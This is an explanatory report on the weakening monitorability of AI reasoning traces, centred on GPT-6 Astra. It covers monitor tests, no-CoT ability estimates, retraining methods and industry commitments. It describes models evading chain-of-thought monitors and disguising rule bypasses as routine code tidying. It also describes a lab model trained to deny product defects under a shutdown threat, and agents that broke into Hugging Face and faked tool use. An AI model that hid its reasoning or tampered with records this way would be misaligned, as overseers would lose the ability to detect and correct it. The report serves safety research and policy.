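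By December the institute had test results. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The best model the institute had tested before could do this only for problems that take such a student about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their traces when told to, but they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words.

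The institute also looked at whether models behave as if they are being watched. In one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its trace that evaluators were reading it. A model that detects a reader may still use the trace as working memory, but it has an incentive to be selective about what it writes there. AISI's researchers think monitoring remains useful where misbehaviour is hard to conceal or takes long reasoning. They see no sign that the trends will reverse on their own.

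### What happened with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and reported that its chain of thought was substantially less monitorable than those of its earlier models. The main evidence comes from tests that do not push the model to hide anything. Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI designed most of these tests in 2025 for *Monitoring Monitorability*.

In each test, the model does a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first model did. In some tests, the experimenters make one change, such as adding a hint, and the monitor has to tell whether it influenced the answer. In others, the problem has only a few valid solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took. In the rest, the monitor has to predict a measurable property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a programming task.

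The score is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% of real cases and clears 90% of innocent ones scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero because it clears no innocent cases.

The monitor scored lower on Astra than on Sol at most trace lengths when given only the trace, though the gap narrowed as traces got longer. It scored higher on Astra when given only actions and final outputs, and lower again at most lengths when given everything. The table compares the two models' traces on five tests when both produced similar amounts of text, excluding empty traces.

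| Test | Short traces | Long traces |
|---|---|---|
| Health questions with evidence missing | No worse than Sol | Gap largely gone |
| Covert side tasks (ShadeArena) | Slightly less revealing | Gap largely gone |
| Impossible coding tasks | Less revealing | Gap largely gone |
| Health questions with a patient's opinion | Less revealing | Still less revealing |
| Destructive actions | Less revealing | Still less revealing |

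Most of the overall fall came from Astra's shorter traces, which were more often empty or nearly empty and often left out or played down the evidence the monitor needed. Comparing traces of equal length therefore understates the change a developer would see in practice. At medium reasoning effort, Astra wrote much less than Sol and scored lower on almost every test.

Two of the tests point to a problem that longer traces do not fix. On the health questions that included a patient's opinion and on the destructive-action test, the experimenters' change shifted Astra's answers, but its traces contained reasons that looked independent of it. The thyroid experiment by Bürger and colleagues showed much the same pattern. On the health questions, however, Astra's final answers included an acknowledgment of the influence more often than Sol's did, so some of the information was available outside the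 trace.

Wording can matter a great deal, as the coding tasks show. Astra often described a way around the rules as ordinary tidying of the code, while Sol more openly called it bypassing a constraint. OpenAI attributes most of the gap on short traces to the monitor's threshold for suspicion, and does not treat Astra's milder wording as proof of deliberate concealment.

OpenAI attributes the overall result to two causes: Astra seems to have less need to put its reasoning into words, and it seems less inclined to do so. The tests do not show how much each contributed. A model that writes nothing on an easy task may never have needed to write, may have needed to until it learned a quicker method, or may have lost the habit. The recovery on longer traces suggests that, on several tests, Astra's text is still informative when there is enough of it.

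The reasoning Astra needed for hard tasks was also still visible in its trace. OpenAI chose mathematics problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, and asked it to solve them covertly while doing unrelated programming work. A monitor that could read both the trace and the actions always detected the mathematics. OpenAI concludes that Astra cannot hide necessary reasoning in unrelated text, and that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks it can do without a trace. However, OpenAI and AISI both found that recent models were better than earlier ones at avoiding detection when researchers instructed them to misbehave.

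GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, moved further in the same direction. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays OpenAI's summary of its safety tests, which says the model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading CoT monitoring in some tests. The model also showed more signs of knowing that it was being evaluated. This is evidence that the problem did not correct itself between releases. It is weak evidence about whether models need their visible reasoning less, since a model can get better at evading a monitor while relying on its trace just as much.

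Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks OpenAI is too reassured by the mathematics test. A conspirator who knows the police will read his notebook can still use it for train times and prices and leave out the plot. Similarly, a model could use its trace for the innocent parts of a harmful project and work out the incriminating parts without writing them down. The test could not detect this, because the forbidden task was itself the long calculation. OpenAI's conclusion holds only where the incriminating part of a plan is also the part that requires long reasoning.

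### The dispute over the cause

OpenAI ties the change to Astra's greater general ability. It is fairly confident that its grading put no significant direct pressure on the traces, and quite confident that changes in architecture don't explain why Astra has more control over what its traces contain. That control increased during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with OpenAI's earlier models, and it rose together with the ability to work without a trace. Pachocki attributes the ability to work without a trace to better pretraining. But OpenAI is still investigating, and a correlation between two abilities in one line of models doesn't show that one caused the other, since the same training data could have produced both.

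Mowshowitz agrees that general progress accounts for much of the decline but believes that something else contributed. His clearest argument is that the no-CoT time horizon in mathematics grew more than general progress would explain. AISI's first estimate for Astra was 30.9 minutes, about 8.6 times Sol's 3.6 minutes. From general progress alone, Mowshowitz would have expected 5 to 9 minutes, or 1.4 to 2.5 times Sol's time horizon.

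He also points out that reinforcement learning previously reduced models' control over their traces, as OpenAI reported earlier in 2026 in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. He notes that Astra's monitorability fell most on tests where a model might have an incentive to avoid monitoring, such as those on destructive actions, covert tasks and health. The possible causes he names include Astra's limited use of recurrent depth, whose effect OpenAI considers minimal, and training data that now includes many discussions of how AI companies read traces.

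These arguments differ in strength. AISI warned that its estimate might be too high because Astra could have seen some of the problems in training, so part of the unexplained increase may be measurement error. The pattern across tests also has a benign explanation. Choosing a destructive action or deferring to a patient's opinion takes little computation, so a more capable model would stop writing about such choices first. The reversal during reinforcement learning is harder to dismiss. Models' control over their traces had already grown along with ability from GPT-5.5 to Sol, but greater ability alone does not explain why control began to rise during reinforcement learning only with Astra.

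If general ability caused the whole decline in monitorability from Sol to Astra, every stronger model should be harder to monitor, whichever company makes it. Mowshowitz thinks CoT monitoring would then probably not survive another year unless developers found a way to improve it, and might not last six months. If something particular to Astra's training caused part of the decline, extrapolating from these two models would exaggerate the trend, and OpenAI might be able to find and remove the cause, so Mowshowitz would prefer OpenAI to be at fault.

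Running the same tests on equally capable models from other companies could help decide between these accounts. If those models also jumped far above the earlier trend, general ability would look like a better explanation. If only Astra did, the cause would more likely be its training, its architecture or contamination of the test.

### Is one generation a trend?

The main objection to this case is that it relies heavily on one developer's tests of one generation of models. In December 2025, Guan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use had not materially reduced monitorability. They gave reasons to expect a later decline, including penalties on long traces, larger models and new architectures. But a forecast that extended the trend in their results would have missed the fall that OpenAI reported nine months later, and one that extends the trend from Astra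 could be just as wrong.

The comparison between Astra and Sol may also overstate the fall. OpenAI used Sol as the monitor for both models, so Sol was reading its own writing style in one case and a newer model's in the other. When OpenAI's researchers examined individual results, they attributed some of the differences to mistakes by the monitor or the grader.

Defenders of the view can reply that the evidence no longer comes only from OpenAI. Google DeepMind has acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors, as 凤凰网科技 notes, and AISI has found weakening properties in its own tests of models from several companies. What models can do without writing also began growing well before Astra. It has doubled yearly, and although that pace could slow, the trend does not depend on OpenAI's monitorability scores.

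This reply has good evidence, from several years of models, that models need to reason in text for fewer tasks. The evidence that their traces have become less revealing is weaker. It is much more recent, and OpenAI's own results show that much of the loss disappears when Astra writes more. AISI measured abilities that could help Astra escape monitoring, but made no claim about how monitorable the model was overall.

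## The case that developers' choices will decide

A third group of researchers thinks visible reasoning could survive or disappear, depending on what developers do. Developers choose the architecture, training data and rewards, which affect how much a model needs its trace and how much the trace reveals. Korbak and colleagues took this position in July 2025. People who share it see the results for GPT-6 Astra as a warning about practices that companies can still change.

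### What Korbak and colleagues asked for

Korbak and colleagues called monitorability fragile because it may depend on how companies happen to train models today. They described threats that are easier to miss than a new architecture or a penalty on long traces. If a company rewards final answers for looking good, the traces may change too, because the same network writes both. If human raters see the traces, their reactions can shape the reward for later training, even if developers don't grade traces during that training. Engineers who use traces to find and close loopholes in training tasks may also, over several training runs, end up favouring models whose traces reveal less.

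The paper asked developers to build standard tests of monitorability, publish the results in the safety reports for new models, and consider them when deciding what to train and release. It suggested testing how readable traces are, what models can do without them, whether changing a trace changes the answer, and how often a monitor catches misbehaviour. Existing tests of faithfulness did not distinguish a model's need to write out its reasoning from its tendency to do so.

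A company that saw monitorability fall during training could, for example, go back to an earlier version of the model. One that adopted an architecture without readable traces could publicly explain why. Korbak and colleagues thought a large gain in good behaviour might justify a small loss of monitorability, and that an unconditional promise to keep traces as they are could rule out better safety methods. They made no recommendation on showing traces to users, because doing so could push companies to train the traces to look safe.

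The paper's authors disagreed about OpenAI's Astra model. At the start of September 2026, The Information reported in *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* that a new technique had improved the model's performance but would make it reveal less of its thinking. The technique was recurrent depth, in which a network runs the same layers several times before it writes a token. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research said that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (quoted in Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). His colleague Buck Shlegeris worried that OpenAI could now massively increase the recurrence.

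Pachocki, who also co-wrote the paper, answered that Astra's depth was still close to GPT-4's and that he wanted to keep confused reporting from setting off a race. Mowshowitz's *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026) collects the replies. Korbak, by then at OpenAI, wrote that the day a leading company trained an unmonitorable recurrent model would be one of the darkest in AI so far, but that this was not that day. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was not too worried about doubling the effective number of layers, but he feared a slide towards many more. They all thought readable reasoning was worth keeping, but disagreed about how far OpenAI had gone and whether it would stop there.

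### Training a model to write informative traces

If developers' choices matter this much, a company should be able to repair a model whose traces have become uninformative, and there is some evidence that it can. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that grading only a model's final output can still teach the model to write innocent-looking traces, and that two changes to the training reduce the problem. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence.

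Anwar and colleagues note that training shapes a trace to help the model produce a good answer, while a monitor uses the trace to predict what the model will do. Details the monitor needs can therefore disappear if they don't help the answer. To counter this, the researchers train the model to write traces that carry as much information as possible about its output.

The quantity they increase is called conditional mutual information, written I(O; Z | X), where X is the prompt, Z the trace and O the output. It measures how much reading the trace reduces uncertainty about the output, for someone who has already seen the prompt. To estimate it, the researchers sample several traces for one prompt, each with its output, and then calculate how probable each output would be after every one of those traces. The reward for trace i is

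reward = (1 ÷ length of output i) × [log P(output i | prompt, trace i) − log (average of P(output i | prompt, trace k) over all sampled traces k)]

Suppose there are four traces, and one of them leads to a one-token answer. If that answer has a probability of 0.9 after its own trace and 0.1 after each of the other three, the average is 0.3 and the reward is log(0.9 ÷ 0.3), or about 1.1. If the answer has a probability of 0.9 after all four traces, the reward is log 1, or zero, so a trace gets no reward when its answer is just as likely after the others.

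A model could earn this reward dishonestly by inventing a code. It might write "let me check" whenever it was about to cheat, which would tie the trace to the output, but a reader would learn nothing from it. Anwar and colleagues discourage this by penalising the model for changing which outputs tend to follow a given trace. If the original model did not usually cheat after "let me check", giving the phrase that new meaning would incur a penalty. The researchers choose how much change to permit. They also focus training on the least informative 75% of traces, so that the model cannot raise its average by improving traces that were already good.

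The method computes its reward entirely from the model's own probabilities, so it needs no monitor during training. The model therefore gets no feedback about what a particular monitor would miss, and researchers do not have to know in advance what misbehaviour to look for. Earlier attempts to reward models directly for a monitor's accuracy brought only limited and inconsistent gains.

Anwar and colleagues tested the method on three models with damaged traces:

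- They trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter traces, which left out some of its reasoning.
- They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to pass visible programming tests while evading a monitor. It learned to write code that failed hidden tests, and to conceal this in its traces.
- They trained another copy of GPT-OSS-120B on invented documents that taught it to hide product defects from customers, and then described a monitor and a threat of shutdown if its reasoning gave it away. The model learned to deny defects and to make its strategy less visible, although no document contained an example of disguised reasoning.

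| Model | Measure | Damaged | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortened traces | Quality of traces on science questions (0 to 4; 3.79 before the damage) | 3.48 | about 3.66 |
| Cheating programmer | Solutions that cheat | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Cheating programmer | Cheating that the monitor catches | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Customer support | Defects that the model denies | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Customer support | False denials that the monitor catches | 39.5% | 93.1% |

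Multiplying these rates gives the share of cases in which the model misbehaved and the monitor missed it. That share fell from about 85% to about 17% for the programming model, and from about 34% to under 2% for the customer-support model. Much of the improvement came from the models misbehaving less often. The programming model mostly switched to traces that already led to correct code before the retraining. This is welcome, but a developer who wants to find hidden misbehaviour in an existing model would learn less from a method that also changes how the model behaves.

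The penalty against private codes had a drawback. Without the penalty, the monitor caught 54.5% of the programming model's cheating but also flagged 20.1% of honest solutions. With the penalty, it flagged only 3.9% of honest solutions.

In the model with shortened traces, retraining recovered only 56% of the lost quality on the science questions, 42% on a broad set of exam questions and 24% on competition mathematics. The original loss was small, so this experiment is weak evidence about whether the method could repair badly degraded traces.

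It is less clear how much retraining makes a trace more load-bearing. The reward favours traces that affect the output, so it trains a model to use its trace, but it does not remove the model's ability to answer without one. Anwar and colleagues used Du and colleagues' method to check for consequential steps. In an undamaged GPT-OSS-120B, the share of traces with at least one such step rose from 41.9% to 45.5%, a difference well within the margin of error, while the average trace grew from 71 sentences to 115.

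All three damaged models were made in the lab, and the method has not yet been tested on a naturally occurring failure in a stronger agent. Later training might also undo the improvement. Anwar and colleagues explain in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* that a monitor may also fail to extract the right information from a trace that contains it. Still, the experiments show that traces can become more informative without anyone training the model to satisfy a monitor, which counts against the idea that decline is irreversible.

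### Why a company might keep traces readable

Readable traces are useful to the companies themselves. Korbak and colleagues point out that the traces help engineers notice when a model has memorised a test or when a bug in the testing software has spoiled a result. The traces can also alert engineers to a model's aims before it acts on them.

Investigators rely on chain-of-thought traces after something has gone wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and researchers from METR and Redwood Research investigated. Greenblatt, who took part, said they had relied heavily on the traces. The agents had shown an interest in tampering with their own records, including by faking tool use. Greenblatt thinks that agents able to reason at length in their activations could have built an elaborate false account of events without any sign of the plan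 in their text.

According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, the company monitors all external use of the model that involves tools, even though this takes significant computation. But shorter reasoning saves computation on every answer, while a readable trace may be useful only when an investigator needs it. Some of the benefit of readable traces also goes to the public and other companies, so each company has reason to protect them less than would be best for everyone.

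Developers don't always have to choose between low cost and readability. When Anwar and colleagues repaired the model whose traces had been shortened, it kept about 80% of the reduction in length on the science questions. A company could therefore shorten its traces and then recover some of the lost readability, if it measured the loss and thought the repair worth the effort.

### Promises and proposed standards

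In April 2026, OpenAI promised to report monitorability results for its leading reasoning models as long as this kind of monitoring remains an important part of its safety strategy. It also added results for several older models and released test data and code so other companies could run the same tests. Those tests later revealed Astra's decline.

With Astra, OpenAI went further and promised that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit", with an exception for new ways of showing that a model's good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations. OpenAI has not put a number on the limit. Mowshowitz considers the commitment vague and wants the company to name the limit so that others can follow its example. A numerical limit would also let outsiders tell if OpenAI had broken its promise.

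The Frontier Model Forum proposed norms for the whole industry in January. It advised developers not to train reasoning traces to "look nice", and to prefer architectures that can do long reasoning only in written text until other methods of inspecting models offer similar insight. Both recommendations begin with "all else equal", and the forum adds that other considerations may override them. Companies can therefore endorse both without giving up any particular design.

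Public reporting is patchy too. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that companies give outside researchers access to traces and publish four indicators: how natural the traces are, how faithful they are, how well monitoring detects misbehaviour, and how much the traces add to monitoring. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none of them published all four. Constantin (2026) explains in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that, under a code of practice in Europe, companies file this kind of report with the EU's AI Office.

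The dispute over Astra led to calls for firmer measures. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also co-wrote the 2025 paper, urged Pachocki to help set up an industry-wide monitorability standard with proper technical specifications. Jasmine Wang, who had also signed the paper, wanted several companies to commit to avoiding reasoning in activations. The policy writer Dean Ball argued for laws establishing independent audits, because people were debating Astra's design with almost no reliable information. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki called for mandatory safety standards that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce.

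A company can break its promises about training by accident. OpenAI discovered that it had unintentionally graded traces while training some of its models. It concluded that the error was unlikely to have had substantial effects, and Redwood Research, which reviewed OpenAI's investigation, judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the added concern. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has disclosed a similar accident. Companies therefore need automatic checks to make sure they follow their own rules about training.

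### Pacing AI by how well it predicts text

Pachocki attributes the decline partly to improved pretraining, which lets models do more without writing out their reasoning. Better reporting and careful training would not address this cause. A company that wanted to slow it would have to limit pretraining itself. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Pachocki proposed shared limits on AI development, based partly on a measure called perplexity.

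Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower values meaning better predictions. It is

perplexity = exp(−average log probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next)

If a model gave the next two tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity on them would be 4, the same as if each had been one of four equally likely tokens.

A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, took up the idea of shared limits in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want companies to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and to require safeguards before each further step (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The proposal is about human control in general, but a perplexity limit would also affect written reasoning, because OpenAI has found that models with lower perplexity can do more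 without writing out their reasoning.

That finding comes from *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang, Aiden Low, Pachocki and others at OpenAI. They also found that some architectural changes improve models' ability to reason without a written chain of thought. A cap on perplexity would therefore slow one source of this ability, but a company could still develop it by changing the architecture. A cap also wouldn't stop models from learning to control what they write. The researchers found that reinforcement learning and training on other models' text can both increase that control.

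A perplexity limit might also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which it would leave unrestricted. Companies that could no longer improve what a model does in a single pass would have to get more of their progress from what it does over many passes, much of it in writing. The gap between what models can do with and without a trace would then widen, and traces would stay load-bearing for hard tasks. But the additional reinforcement learning might give models more control over their traces, and a model could still depend on its text while getting better at leaving out what a monitor is looking for. A perplexity limit would therefore work better alongside a separate limit on architecture and regular tests of monitorability.

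### Whether restraint can hold

The main objection to relying on developers' choices is that companies compete. If models that reason in their activations turn out to be much better or cheaper, a company that avoids them will lose customers to competitors that don't. Mowshowitz expects companies to give up too much monitorability by default, and doubts that they will keep opaque reasoning limited if more of it works better. Astra's use of recurrent depth shows that developers are tempted by opaque reasoning, and Forkast relays reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind are exploring similar designs.

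Some people inside OpenAI doubt that companies should coordinate around traces. Joshua Achiam argues that reading traces is too brittle to be a basis for long-term safety, and that efforts to understand models should go far beyond it. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that eventual failure is no reason to break something useful before a replacement exists. Achiam's point is a good argument against relying only on traces, but a company can invest in other methods without giving up traces early.

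Defenders of restraint reply that losing oversight also hurts the company that loses it. Micah Carroll, who works on safety at OpenAI, expects monitorability to become a major bottleneck for responsible developers soon, because the harm from a given amount of bad behaviour grows with a model's abilities. He thinks agreeing on shared limits should be in everyone's interest, since nobody wants very capable models that can do serious damage undetected. Mowshowitz believes OpenAI has already shown some restraint by using far less recurrent depth than it could have, partly to protect the traces.

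This reply is convincing as long as opaque reasoning brings only modest gains. If the gains were large, a company might profit for some time before poor oversight caused it visible trouble, and competitors would feel pressure to follow. Voluntary promises would then be hard to keep, and the outcome would depend more on enforceable rules. A rule on architecture looks easier to enforce than most, because an auditor with access to a design can calculate a bound on its opaque serial depth before the company trains the model. Regulators would still have to decide what counts as readable, and they have no comparable way to calculate how faithfully a model's traces will reflect its reasoning.

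## How much models can do without writing anything down

How soon anyone would need such rules depends on how much models can already do without written reasoning, how fast that ability is growing, and whether companies control what is causing that growth. This is the first point on which the three views disagree.

### A time horizon for immediate answers

Researchers measure no-CoT ability by how long a person would take to do the same tasks. Ward and colleagues built the broadest set of tests, *Think Fast*, for the June 2026 paper in which they found the yearly doubling. *Think Fast* combines several dozen benchmarks, or sets of questions with known answers, ranging from arithmetic and chess puzzles to spotting sabotage in an AI agent's records. Each question has an estimate of how long it would take a person, and the model has to answer at once.

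Most of the benchmarks, 31 in the public version, require a single-token answer, such as a letter or a number. Another six allow longer answers, such as a program. The model gets another forward pass for each token it writes, so it can spread some of its working over a longer answer. The main estimate therefore uses only the single-token tasks.

Raw accuracy includes lucky guesses. The usual correction is (accuracy − chance) ÷ (1 − chance). GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from earlier in 2026, answered 64% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly without reasoning. Each question had four options, so chance was 25% and the corrected score is (64 − 25) ÷ (100 − 25), or 52%.

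The researchers then fit a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from certain success on very short tasks to certain failure on very long ones:

success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^s)

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, s sets how steeply the model's success rate falls as t grows, and h is the time horizon, the value of t at which the model succeeds half the time. If h is 20 minutes and s is 0.55, the model succeeds on 68% of 5-minute tasks and 32% of 80-minute tasks.

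The researchers weight every benchmark equally in the fit, although the smallest has 36 questions and the largest more than 5,000. To measure how much the result depends on the particular benchmarks and questions, they repeat the fit 10,000 times on random resamples and allow for errors in the human times. The interval covers the middle 95% of the results.

### The trend before Astra

For GPT-5.5, this method gave a horizon of 3.0 minutes, with an interval from 0.84 to 62 minutes. The top of that interval is more than seventy times the bottom, so the figure is a very rough estimate of the length of task the model could handle.

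The growth rate is more reliable. If the human times were all twice as long as they should be, every model's horizon would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same. At one doubling a year, a horizon of 3 minutes in 2026 corresponds to between one and two seconds in 2019, when the data start. A person needs about that long to finish a familiar phrase.

Greenblatt's earlier measurements used only competition mathematics. In December 2025 he estimated a horizon of about 3.5 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and a doubling time of about nine months. That is somewhat faster than the trend across the wider set of tasks, perhaps because models improved faster at mathematics than at the rest. Horizons rose slowly and fairly regularly in both series, and the *Think Fast* paper's median forecast was that they could pass 7 minutes by 2028.

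### What Astra can do in one pass

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* applies the same tests to Astra. The researchers told the model to give the final answer as its first token, without planning or checking. It complied almost perfectly and used no hidden reasoning tokens. It scored at least as high as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, with an average gain of 19.5 percentage points.

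| Task, answered without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 64% | 89% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (finding the rule behind coloured grids) | 28% | 92% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (harder puzzles of the same kind) | 1% | 55% |
| Chained lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Predicting the result of a software test | 54% | 98% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
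| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| KenKen (arithmetic grid puzzles) | 3% | 15% |

The chained lookups bear most directly on the argument from architecture. In these tasks each item leads to the next, so the model has to find the second before it can look for the third. Astra followed chains of up to ten links without an error. Ten dependent steps fit easily within a hundred layers, so the result doesn't contradict the theorems. But Astra used much more of the depth that the theorems allow than the Qwen3 models that He and colleagues tested, which could hardly follow four rearrangements of cups.

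Sudoku and KenKen stayed hard for models. People solve these puzzles by trying a number, following the consequences and going back when they hit a contradiction, and it is not obvious how a model could repeat that process in a single pass. Crosswords also combine many constraints, since each answer limits the ones that cross it. The low scores suggest that models still need to write out their steps to do this kind of search, even on puzzles a person could solve in a few minutes.

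Some of the measured jump may come from differences in how the researchers tested the models. They gave Astra a new prompt that helped draw out immediate answers, while the GPT-5.5 scores come from the original paper, which used an older prompt. They also took one answer per question from Astra and eight from earlier models. The researchers doubt that either difference matters much. A better prompt would hardly explain a rise from 1% to 55% on ARC-AGI-2, but it could explain much of a smaller gain, such as the 6 points on sudoku.

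### Why the estimate is soft

The researchers estimate that Astra's horizon is between 8 minutes and 1 hour, probably around 15 to 40 minutes. They reached that range only after adding hypothetical tasks.

Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, which shows only that its limit lies somewhere above them. The suite also has few long tasks that Astra might have failed, and Astra did badly on some short puzzles. Its success rate therefore hardly fell on tasks that take humans longer, and the fitted curve was almost flat.

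A flat curve gives absurd predictions for long tasks. On the single-token tasks alone, the horizon is 2.5 hours and the steepness s is only 0.276. With those values, the formula predicts that Astra would succeed, without writing anything down, on about 27% of tasks that take a person 96 hours.

To correct for this, the researchers invented ten benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail them all. They chose ten to balance the ten saturated benchmarks. The estimate then fell from 2.5 hours to about 19 minutes.

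| Tasks in the fit | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Single-token tasks | 2.5 hours | 13 minutes to no useful upper limit |
| Single-token tasks and ten invented benchmarks | 19 minutes | 8 minutes to 1 hour |
| All 37 benchmarks | 4.1 hours | 35 minutes to 1,157 hours |
| All 37 and ten invented benchmarks | 25 minutes | 13 minutes to 1.3 hours |
| Single-token tasks without the saturated benchmarks | 9 minutes | Not given |

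A commenter on the analysis objected that the curve fitted to the real data does not predict these failures, so the assumption needs other evidence. The researchers answered that Astra already fails many puzzles that take people a few minutes, and that a suite with longer versions of those puzzles would surely have included some it could not do. Adding just one invented benchmark of 32-hour tasks lowers the median estimate from 7.2 hours to 1.6.

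The answer is persuasive about the direction of the correction but does not settle its size. The median horizon is 1.1 hours with one invented benchmark of 1-hour tasks and 13 minutes with twenty. The interval of 8 minutes to 1 hour assumes ten invented benchmarks, so it leaves out the uncertainty about how many to add. The lower end is more reliable than the upper, because almost every version of the fit gives an interval entirely above 6 minutes, but how far the horizon is above 6 minutes depends mostly on assumptions.

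The comparison with GPT-5.5 has a similar flaw, because GPT-5.5's 3.0 minutes came from a fit without invented tasks, and adding them would probably have lowered that figure too. The sixfold rise from 3.0 to about 19 minutes may therefore understate the change. At one doubling a year, a sixfold rise would take more than two and a half years, but Astra came out less than six months after the end of the original data.

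An average also hides how unevenly the ability has grown. Sixteen of the benchmarks gave usable individual horizons, ranging from 15 seconds for KenKen to 2.6 hours for detecting sabotage from an agent's actions alone. A typical horizon is only a few minutes. The researchers suggest comparing that value with GPT-5.5's 3.0 minutes. This would make the two models look alike, but it would leave out exactly the benchmarks that Astra has mastered.

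Astra's horizon for reliable success is much shorter and depends less on the invented tasks. It succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 1 minute if the invented tasks are excluded, and 1.5 minutes if they are included. So even if Astra gets half of all 20-minute tasks right without writing anything down, it can dependably do only those that take a person a minute or two.

### The estimates for mathematics

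AISI measured the horizon only on mathematics, which avoids mixing very different skills. It first estimated Astra's horizon at about 30 minutes, then at about 40 in its December report. As 凤凰网科技 points out, the December figure is an estimate of how hard the problems are for a strong competition student.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* finds a similar result using only the competition problems in the *Think Fast* suite, with a median of 24 minutes and an interval from 17 to 41. This estimate does not rely on invented tasks. Results from both sets of tests thus indicate that Astra can do competition mathematics of roughly half an hour's difficulty without writing out its working.

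They could still share an error. AISI warned that Astra may have seen some problems in training, and the same warning applies to the *Think Fast* benchmarks because they are public. Contamination especially distorts a test of immediate answers, because a model can recall a solution in one pass even when finding it would take thousands.

Two other results make it unlikely that memorization explains everything. Astra gained as much on artificial tasks such as chained lookups, whose answers a model is less likely to have seen, as it did in mathematics. Its mathematics score also rose by another 12 points when the researchers added 500 meaningless counting tokens to the prompt, and the extra computation should not help a model that is only recalling a memorized answer. Neither result shows how much of the half hour would remain on unpublished problems.

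### Why the ability grows

Pretraining improves what a model can do in a single forward pass, partly because much of the training text leaves out intermediate steps. A textbook may print a problem followed immediately by its answer. To give the correct answer a high probability, the model has to work it out without writing down any steps.

Such gains barely lower perplexity. Suppose a passage of 100 tokens contains one answer that requires calculation, and a better model raises that answer's probability from 0.1 to 0.9. The average log probability rises by log(9) ÷ 100, or 0.022, so perplexity falls by only about 2%. Once a model has mastered grammar and common facts, more of its remaining gains come from predictions like this one. A small further drop in perplexity can therefore accompany a large improvement in what the model can do without writing anything down.

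Pachocki and his co-workers at OpenAI studied how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models affect no-CoT ability and control over the trace. They found that lower perplexity and some architectural changes raise no-CoT ability. They call both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as companies build more intelligent systems.

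Outside OpenAI, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) also found a strong correlation, using evidence from open and closed models. *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (Barlark, 2026), an AI-written summary of that post, reports that the check on open models covered 25 of them and measured perplexity on one research team's internal code, documents and messages. The models are unlikely to have trained on this private text. The summary also gives an estimate of 25 minutes, with a range of 15 to 50, for an internal OpenAI model.

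Closed models are harder to test without reasoning because their developers do not always let users turn it off. The post excluded any Claude model that reasoned on more than 10% of the questions, and marked an answer wrong if the model had reasoned before giving it. This scoring keeps written reasoning from being counted as no-CoT ability, but it makes some models look weaker than they are.

The correlation would support OpenAI's account of Astra if Astra lay on the same line as earlier models. OpenAI included Astra when fitting the line, and an extreme point pulls a fitted line towards itself, so Astra appears to follow the trend. A fairer test is to fit the line to the older models alone and see where Astra falls. Barlark reports that Astra then lies about 6.6 standard deviations above the line on one benchmark, and GPT-6.2 Astra about 8 above it on another. A standard deviation here is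 the typical distance of the older models from the line.

Those distances are not a sound basis for odds, because there are few older models and Astra's perplexity may lie beyond the range they cover, where the trend may not stay linear. The two figures also come from different benchmarks, so they do not show that the gap grew between releases. Still, if the summary reports them correctly, better text prediction alone does not explain Astra's performance. This supports Mowshowitz's suspicion that something more specific contributed. Recurrent depth is an obvious candidate, although OpenAI discounts it. Contaminated problems could also raise a score above the line.

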